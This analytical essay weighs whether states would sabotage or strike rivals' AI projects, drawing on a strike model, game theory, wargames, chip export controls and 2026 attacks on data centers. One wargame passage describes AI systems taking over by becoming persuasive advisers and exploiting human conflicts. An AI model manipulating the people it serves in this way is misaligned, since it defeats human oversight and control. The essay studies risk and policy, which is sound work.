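A country that lost most of its chips would probably use the rest differently. In the model, the government can give 90 percent of the surviving compute to the leading developer, which then spends all of it on research and training. Before the attack, that developer used 37 percent of its compute to serve customers. Pooling compute this way nearly cancels out the delay from a large attack. After a smaller attack, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had without one.

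Suppose the leading developer has a quarter of the country's compute and uses 63 percent of it for research and training, or 0.25 × 0.63 = 16 percent of the national total. If an attack destroys 80 percent of the country's compute and the government pools the rest and gives 90 percent of it to the leading project, that project gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent of the original total. The country has lost most of its compute, and its hospitals and businesses may have to do without AI, but its most dangerous project has slightly more compute than before.

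This calculation assumes that the attack is what causes the pooling. As the author recognizes, a government that believed ASI would decide its future might take over its AI industry anyway. The leading project would then already have 90 percent of the country's compute. Destroying 80 percent of that would leave the project with 18 percent of the country's original compute, so the attack would have its full effect. Pooling therefore protects a target best if its government did not take ASI very seriously before the attack, which is more likely if the attack comes early.

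### If the target does not race on

The author assumes that the target keeps building data centers on its original schedule. In practice, investors and insurers might refuse to back buildings that could be bombed. The author expects this to discourage private construction but thinks a government might fund the data centers itself, since an enemy's willingness to attack them would show how important they were.

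If private investment collapsed and the government didn't replace it, the delay could be far longer than in the model. If the government spent more than private companies had planned to, the delay would be shorter. The target might also stop trying to build ASI, as supporters of MAIM hope, but the model can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because the author assumes that the target continues.

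The model also takes the share of chips destroyed as given, so it doesn't estimate whether an attacker could destroy that many. The author thinks a multi-year delay would require attacking many sites in a nuclear-armed country at once. A war on that scale might interrupt trade and construction in both countries. This would lengthen the target's delay but also delay the attacker, who might gain little ground in the race.

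A preemptive attack would be particularly difficult for China, which would have to destroy much more compute than the United States would, with armed forces less able to reach the other side's territory. China also depends heavily on imported chips, so attacking the supply to American developers would reduce its own. The author considers a Chinese preemptive attack almost infeasible. Delaney's 60 percent estimate for a Chinese attack that causes at least six months' delay covers both cyberattacks and missiles, but these results suggest that cyberattacks should account for nearly all of it.

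China can also apply less economic pressure. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, but the author thinks the United States could get them from Australia and Canada or loosen its own environmental rules to produce more. That leaves spying and hacking as China's most practical tools. Hacking may become less useful over time, because attackers can't use a software flaw once defenders fix it, and developers can disconnect their most important machines from the internet after a few serious attacks.

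An attacker might also be unable to use the time it gained well. Even if it attacked to make AI safer, the target would see that it was under military threat and would probably move its research to hidden or hardened sites under military control. Its developers would have even less reason to slow down or share what they knew about risks. A two-year delay under these conditions could do less for safety than a six-month delay that both countries had agreed to.

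Milder measures may deter better than missiles, which the author finds a poor deterrent. Cyberattacks alone might stop a government from letting AI systems do AI research, and sanctions that threatened economic collapse might persuade leaders to give up a project. The author says nobody knows how well either would work. A chip embargo would be fairly easy to add to the model, since it is another way of lowering the forecast of a country's compute. Estimating how much economic pain would change a government's mind would be much harder.

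### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study why a state would choose to attack, which the strike model doesn't explain. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The United States and China can each cooperate or sabotage. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but the equilibrium is for both to sabotage, since neither can then do better by changing only its own choice.

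These invented payoffs to one of the states have the same structure:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 2 |

Sabotage is worth one more point whatever the rival does. If both states follow this reasoning, each gets 2 instead of 3.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because players who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating later. That threat is weaker if a breakthrough could leave the loser unable to punish anyone.

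Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that both states share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. In the example, suppose sabotage by either state leads to a more reckless race that lowers each state's payoff by 2 points. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is now worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. But if the rival sabotages, cooperating brings 1 − 2 = −1 and sabotaging brings 2 − 2 = 0. Each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so they still need some way to trust each other.

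A prisoner's dilemma has only two choices, so a state in the model cannot impose an embargo instead of sabotaging a data center. The result also depends on sabotage doing little harm to the saboteur. If the saboteur in the original table lost 2 points through retaliation, cooperation would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Root's equilibrium therefore supports a prediction of low-level, deniable sabotage better than one of bombing.

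### Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercises

Intelligence Rising is a game about AI futures in which players make decisions for governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Espionage and sabotage recurred, and the player in second place sometimes attacked the leader. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it. The facilitators concluded that races were destabilizing and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation.

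The AI Futures Project runs another series of tabletop exercises. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent, drew on about 25 such exercises. Adler describes taking part in one in *A Crisis Simulation Changed How I Think About AI Risk*. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. He played the AI system, which became more capable each round, and he notes that a real superintelligence would have made much better plans than he did.

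MIRI's essay on MAIM, whose author had seen both series, reports that American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides still made progress, but more slowly. The author had yet to see a game in which unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

In these games, sabotage was more a continuing drag on both projects than a step toward war. The games may be a reasonable guide to how states would behave, since a player who can slow a rival without provoking a war has little reason to stop. They are weaker evidence about whether sabotage works, because the rules and the person running the game decide how much damage an attack does. If the people running a game expect AI projects to recover quickly, the projects in it will tend to do so.

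The exercises are also not fully independent of the strike model. The model uses the AI Futures Project's estimates of software progress and a compute forecast by Dean, who helped produce *AI 2027*. If that group is wrong about how fast AI can improve its own successors, both the model and the exercises may understate how long an attack would delay a project.

### A worried China with little leverage

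A player's account of two AI Futures exercises shows that frightened leaders may lack the power to act on their fears. In one game, American leaders who were unusually competent and worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. China was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future benefits. Humans kept control of AI in this game.

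The other game gave these qualities to China, whose leaders considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The United States had more compute and influence, and China had little to offer the Americans in return for slowing down. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, so China also had little time to act, and the AI systems won easily.

China's leaders in this game held the belief that is supposed to push governments toward force. One person involved in the exercise still thought China could have played more aggressively, above all by pressing for a deal early. Conventional missiles did destroy data centers at one point, along with much of the world's compute, but the AI systems still took over. They had become persuasive advisers to people on all sides and used human conflicts to advance their own goals. The strike model leaves out this danger, although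 a war between AI powers would give such systems many conflicts to exploit.

The missile attack also made control of Taiwan more important, because with so many chips destroyed, a month of new production there made up a larger share of the world's compute. If new chips normally add 5 percent to the world's stock each month, they would add 25 percent a month after an attack that destroyed four fifths of that stock. An attacker would then have a strong reason to control who got the new chips, by an embargo or by force.

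### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises are closer to a meeting of presidential advisers. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. The two-hour sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations.

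*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence agencies tell the players that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help.

Players who believed that the first state to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. This is the most direct evidence from any of these exercises that belief in decisive stakes makes people less cautious. But "more aggressive" could mean tighter export controls or a secret cyberattack, so this evidence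 doesn't show that the players would have gone past sanctions.

Players' choices also depended on which danger they feared more. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American development, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues thus found nearly the opposite of what MAIM's defenders predict, which is that fear of losing control would lead states to sabotage each other. One explanation is that an American player who fears runaway AI also has to worry about American projects, which an attack on China would not make safer.

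Many players also wanted to help American developers directly, often through more investment and looser energy regulations. Some saw ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. People who doubt the escalation hypothesis expect a worried government to respond in these ways, although a government could do all of this and still attack.

In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, players had to respond to a cyberattack from an unknown source. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the scenario says they favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, so they wanted a quick way to find out who was responsible. This supports Wildeford and Delaney's concern about attribution: a state that secretly sabotages a rival might trigger retaliation against someone else, or be blamed for an attack that no government ordered.

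### How far to trust the games

There seems to be no published count of how often players in these exercises chose sanctions, sabotage or force. A count from only a few sessions would be weak evidence anyway. If nobody chose force in six independent sessions, the true rate among similar groups could still be as high as 39 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 43 sessions, the upper limit would be about 7 percent. The actual uncertainty is larger because sessions that share rules and facilitators aren't independent.

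A game's starting point can also favor one tool over another. Sanctions take months or years to work, so they will look useless in an exercise that starts nine months before superintelligence. In a game that began five years earlier, players might spend most of their time arguing about export controls. The AI 2027 exercises can help explore what governments might do in an emergency, but they can't show whether governments would let the emergency develop without acting.

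In Two Moonshots, the players discussed options that their imaginary staff had prepared, and in the second turn they received news about an American company instead of a Chinese response. The exercise therefore recorded what Americans were inclined to recommend before anyone retaliated. Players who recommended sabotaging China might change their minds once China responded.

Players also know that nobody will die. They decide in minutes what a government might debate for weeks, and they don't have to persuade a reluctant general or face an election. This could make them more willing to attack than real leaders. But they also don't feel the fear, anger or humiliation of a real crisis, which could make them less willing. Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

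Exercises are good at revealing options a planner might miss and unintended consequences, such as Taiwan becoming more important once data centers are gone. They could also test the escalation hypothesis more directly if researchers gave many groups the same crisis, told a random half that AGI would bring permanent dominance and the other half that rivals would catch up within a year, and recorded which tool each group chose first. Researchers would need a separate team to play the target and enough game time for sanctions to have some effect.

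CNAS divides the path to AGI into phases that would suit such a test: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close, one has it, and both have it. The stakes would be the same in every phase, so if players moved from export controls to sabotage only in the second, the nearness of AGI would matter more than the size of the stakes. Stokes recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China. It could include this comparison, though a government that ran it would have good reason to keep the results secret.

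## What governments have done about rival AI so far

Governments have been making decisions about rivals' AI since at least 2022. The United States has mainly tried to keep advanced chips from China, and China has mainly replied with trade restrictions of its own. Missiles and drones have also hit data centers, but in a war that began for other reasons.

### American chip controls

In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to export certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In April 2025 the Trump administration also halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. It let sales resume three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

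In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is older than the Blackwell chips Trump still withheld. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the third quarter of 2026. The company has since stopped shipping them despite having permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

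The US government tightened the controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International and similar firms filled data centers in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. A new rule requires a license for chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

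The Commerce Department usually drafts such rules, but this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former technology policy official, took this as proof that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had pushed for action for months while Commerce opposed it. Congress is also considering new controls, and White House officials gave comments to congressional staff in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*.

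When Chinese companies found a way around the controls, American officials argued for months before the government required more licenses. A government that expected a rival to reach ASI within a year would probably have moved faster. The dispute also shows that it is risky to attribute a single belief about the stakes to "the United States", because officials at the Treasury and at Commerce wanted different policies and the outcome depended partly on which side won.

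### Selling chips while calling AI decisive

Trump opened his administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan recommends denying advanced compute to adversaries, but less than five months later Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

Some arithmetic shows how hard it is to reconcile the two. At the third-quarter rate, a year of licensed sales would bring in $9.6 billion, a quarter of it for the government. Suppose officials valued AI leadership at $30 trillion, roughly one year of American economic output. On these figures alone, they should refuse the sales if the sales would raise the chance of losing that leadership by more than

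9.6 ÷ 30,000 = 0.00032

or about one chance in 3,000. The true threshold would be even lower, because much of the revenue goes to cover the cost of making the chips.

Officials who approved the sales may have thought the stakes were much smaller than this, or that any decisive moment was far off. But they could also have believed that AI was decisive and that the sales would not help China overall. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump for looser controls by arguing that American companies competing abroad would hold back their Chinese rivals. On this view, every chip China buys from Nvidia is one it doesn't buy from a Chinese company that needs customers to improve. The argument is plausible for ordinary commercial competition, but it is weaker if a rival is close to ASI, because the chips could be useful immediately and a stronger Chinese chip industry would take years to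 develop.

Private interests are another possible explanation. Nvidia gains from the sales whether or not they harm the country, and a president may value the revenue or a good trade deal more than an uncertain advantage in AI.

The easing of the controls fits neither hypothesis well. People who expect economic coercion to remain the main tool predict that frightened leaders will tighten export controls, but these leaders loosened them. The escalation hypothesis concerns leaders who believe that the stakes are decisive and that sanctions are too weak. Leaders who relax sanctions for commercial reasons probably don't hold both beliefs, so their failure to attack doesn't show what more worried leaders would do. The easing does suggest that official talk of dominance is a poor warning sign of force, because the government that used this language was unwilling even to give up chip sales, a much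 smaller sacrifice than using force would involve.

### China's countermeasures

China's strongest economic weapon has been its control of materials. In October 2025 it announced broad new limits on rare earths that would have required foreign companies to get permission to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Officials would have decided case by case on uses in advanced chips and in AI research with possible military applications. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea later that month, China suspended the limits for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

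ABC News reports that the United States eased its chip controls after this meeting, at which the two leaders discussed Chinese purchases of American chips. The timing suggests that the threat to rare earth supplies made chip controls look riskier to Washington, although it doesn't prove that Trump approved the H200 for this reason. The strike model paper questions whether China has much economic leverage, because Australia and Canada could supply rare earths instead. But new mines and processing plants take years to build, so a threat can work in a trade dispute even if it would eventually lose its force.

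In October 2026 China also drafted export controls on AI technologies. These would give it some power to withhold its AI from foreigners, as the United States withholds chips.

In 2025 the dispute between the United States and China over rare earths escalated quickly and then eased, without moving beyond trade policy. Each side found that the other could hurt it economically, and both backed down. Strategists who study escalation usually pay less attention to this kind of retreat.

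China has also responded to the controls by making more of its own chips. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who accuse American officials of stretching the meaning of national security and expect the pressure to speed up the switch to domestic chips. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and has an interest in making the controls look futile. But if China's leaders share the experts' confidence, that is somewhat reassuring, because a country that can replace what it has lost has less reason to fight for it.

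Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a warning that cutting off a rival's supplies can provoke an attack. China has not responded to four years of American chip controls with anything similar. But the controls have never come close to a total cutoff, because China could smuggle chips, rent them abroad, buy weaker ones legally and make some at home. The November 2026 rule closes one of these routes. If the United States closed the others as well, China would face pressure more like Japan's, and its restraint so far would be a less reliable guide to how it would respond.

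### Copying, spying and sabotage

American complaints about Chinese conduct mostly concern theft and copying. Wang Zhiyuan (王智远, 2026) wrote in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu that on September 8, 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes unauthorized distillation of American models as one way Chinese developers make up for their shortage of chips.

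Distillation, theft of a model's files and chip smuggling help a rival catch up but leave the original model working, so they aren't sabotage. The distinction can be hard to maintain in practice because a spy who has broken into a laboratory to copy a model could later corrupt it.

Some attacks have disrupted AI companies without being clear cases of state sabotage. In January 2025 DeepSeek limited new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks, and Chinese media reported that the attacks came from American internet addresses. But attackers often use other people's computers, so the addresses are weak evidence of who was responsible. Criminals also often attack public services that have just become famous, as DeepSeek's had, and interrupting a chatbot doesn't stop its developer from training the next one. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed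 an intern for deliberately interfering with the training of AI models. The case shows that one person with access can disrupt training, but the company did not accuse any government of involvement.

It is hard to judge from public evidence how much states have sabotaged each other's AI. Tampering with a training run can look like a bug, and a company that discovers it may keep quiet to protect its reputation. Bush approved the cyberattacks on Natanz in 2006, and a security company found Stuxnet, the malware used in them, in 2010. If a state had approved a similar campaign against AI in 2024 and kept it hidden for as long, the public would learn of it in 2028. MIRI's observation in April 2025 that nobody had yet seen such sabotage is therefore weak evidence that none had happened.

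### Iranian strikes on data centers in the Gulf

Open attacks on data centers are much easier to confirm. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon said drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near its site in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026).

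Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that fire suppression systems caused water damage. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attack took down two of the three zones in the Emirates, which was more than the design allowed for. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service suffered disruptions, and Amazon told customers to expect a long recovery.

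Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said AWS ran American military work there. Amazon would not comment on this, and nobody outside the American government knows whether the attack affected any military computing. Amazon attributed the Bahrain damage to a near miss, so the Guards may also have overstated their precision.

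Iran's complaint was partly about AI. The American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, and Claude was part of a system that helped choose targets in Iran. On March 31, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 American technology and AI companies, which they accused of supplying targeting data for assassinations. The Guards later claimed further strikes on an Oracle data center in Dubai and on Amazon's site in Bahrain, but IntelliNews could not verify them in *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*.

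Iran's stated aim was to stop an enemy from using AI and cloud computing in a war. In its reported statements, Iran did not mention preventing the United States or the Gulf states from developing more advanced AI. The strikes might have that effect anyway. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* cites a New York Times report that the strikes put trillions of dollars of investment in Gulf AI hubs at risk. A campus planned in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, according to Kahn.

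The attacks are therefore weak evidence about whether fear of a rival's AGI leads to force, but much better evidence about whether force against data centers is practical. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that an attacker can take a data center offline by destroying some of its chillers, without hitting the server halls. This makes a temporary shutdown easier than the strike model implies, though surviving chips can run again once the owner replaces the chillers. A state that wanted years of delay would have to destroy the chips or strike repeatedly.

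Winter-Levy expects such attacks to become more common as AI grows in importance. Wildeford and Delaney argued a year earlier that missile attacks on data centers were far outside what governments consider legitimate. That is less true after 2026, at least in wartime. But Iran was already under heavy bombing when it attacked, so it had much less to lose than a state starting a war.

### The bombing of an AI center in Tehran

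The strongest candidate for a military attack on AI development is the April 6, 2026 airstrike on the computing center of Sharif University of Technology (2026), Iran's leading engineering university. In an open letter, the university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, blamed the United States and Israel and said the attack had destroyed servers and decades of research data. The data center supported Iran's AI platform and other digital services, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

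Tajrishy believes the attack was meant to stop AI work, saying the attackers "did not want us to achieve AI technology", according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. His staff had spent two years training AI models in Persian and had provided services to hundreds of companies. The United States and Israel had given no official reason for hitting Iran's main universities when Al Jazeera published the report.

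There are good reasons to doubt that AI was the main target. The war damaged more than 30 universities and research centers by Iran's count, including a vaccine laboratory, a satellite laboratory and a center for laser research. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) reports that the United States, the European Union and Britain had already sanctioned Sharif over accusations that it worked with Iran's military and nuclear programs. When Israel did explain a strike on another university, run by the Revolutionary Guards, it said it aimed to damage weapons production and development, according to Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards*. A student who worked at Sharif's AI center told Hearst (2026), for *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, that the center had no military connection, but he might not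 have known about all its work.

Asma Abdi, a researcher at the University of Exeter, told Hearst that bombing was destroying whatever technology sanctions had failed to stop. Her claim applies the escalation hypothesis to a country's science as a whole. Sanctions did come before the bombs, which fits the hypothesis, but the United States and Israel did not go to war because sanctions on Iranian universities had failed. Once they were at war, adding a university to the target list was a small further step.

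If the attackers did want to hold back Iranian AI, they can't have feared an Iranian ASI, because Iran was training models in its own language with the equipment it had despite sanctions. An attack on AI would then not require decisive stakes, provided that a war was already under way and the target could do little more to retaliate. This resembles the nuclear cases, where attackers mostly struck much weaker countries.

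### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two leading AI powers have begun to talk. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further discussions. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think such talks are useful partly because they give Washington information about China's progress and weaknesses. Better information could prevent an attack based on a mistaken estimate, but it could also help a worried government choose targets.

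When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government announced the same arrangements but called the subject "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, so the American title is not evidence that the two governments were negotiating over ASI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders ended the visit without a formal AI agreement.

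Wang infers from the timing that an American intelligence mistake may have given the talks some urgency. Wang cites a CNN report that an analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst found the mistake. CNN published the story on September 18, two days before American and Chinese negotiators met in New York. Neither government has linked the incident channel to this case.

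*U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the planned channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's AI models, and that the governments also plan to share testing methods. They still had to settle how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Wang says China wants reciprocal rules and does not want the United States alone to define a serious threat. If they agree, a government whose data centers failed mysteriously could at least ask its rival about the failure before retaliating. The channel would not limit what either country may build, so neither government would have anything to enforce.

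The governments kept their economic conflict separate from the dialogue. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not on the agenda, and the dialogue went ahead soon after the accusations about distillation. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but did not say what these would be.

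Talks don't rule out later force, since the United States attacked Iran twice while negotiating with it. But in those talks American officials were demanding that Iran give up specific activities and had bombers nearby, whereas neither AI power has publicly told the other to stop a project or face attack. Under MAIM, such a threat is supposed to be the main restraint on rivals.

### What the two governments seem to believe

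Official American statements suggest that AI is very important, but not that one project will permanently settle the balance of power. The AI Action Plan mostly concerns faster construction, wider use of AI and exports of American technology to friendly countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its November 2026 rule is part of an effort to promote American technology abroad while protecting national security. A government that sees AI as a valuable industry with military uses can pursue both aims, but it would have to choose between them more often if it thought each exported chip might help a rival reach ASI.

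China's plans emphasize use even more. Its 2025 "AI Plus" policy sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, with use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 90 percent by 2030. A 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. CNAS concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. China's leaders could hold stronger views in private, but if they were already convinced that an American AGI would end China's status as a great power, we might expect them to rush to buy every advanced chip they could and to put AGI at the top of any talks.

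Europe shows that a government's belief in rapid AI progress can be a poor guide to whether it will coerce rivals. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it "already next year". *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quotes her but finds Europe badly prepared for AGI. The Commission has responded with a plan to build more AI in Europe. It has few ways to stop an American or Chinese project, and its officials may expect to benefit from human-level AI rather than lose their independence to whoever builds it.

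### Settled preference or untested belief?

The record could plausibly mean that governments have settled on economic coercion as the way to deal with a rival's AI and will keep using it as AI advances. It could also mean that leaders do not yet believe the stakes are decisive, in which case nobody knows what they will do if they come to believe it.

The lack of an open American or Chinese attack on the other's AI projects hardly helps to choose between the readings. Suppose someone starts out equally confident in both, and thinks there was a 99 percent chance of seeing no such attack by the end of 2026 if the first is right and a 97 percent chance if the second is. Having seen no attack, this person should raise their confidence in the first reading only from 50 percent to

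99 ÷ (99 + 97) = 50.5 percent

The reversals over chip controls are more informative. A settled policy of using economic pressure to hold back a dangerous rival should survive a trade negotiation, but leaders loosened this one several times. That favors the second reading of what they believe. Even if their beliefs changed, they would not necessarily turn to force, because they would first have a lot of room to tighten the controls they have loosened or never fully enforced.

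The dispute within the Trump administration somewhat supports the first reading. When the officials who wanted to be tougher on China won in November 2026, they wrote a stricter licensing rule. They may have had other plans that aren't public. The official reason for the rule was that Chinese companies were getting around existing limits. Bessent, who had pressed for the rule, was also leading the American side of the AI talks with China.
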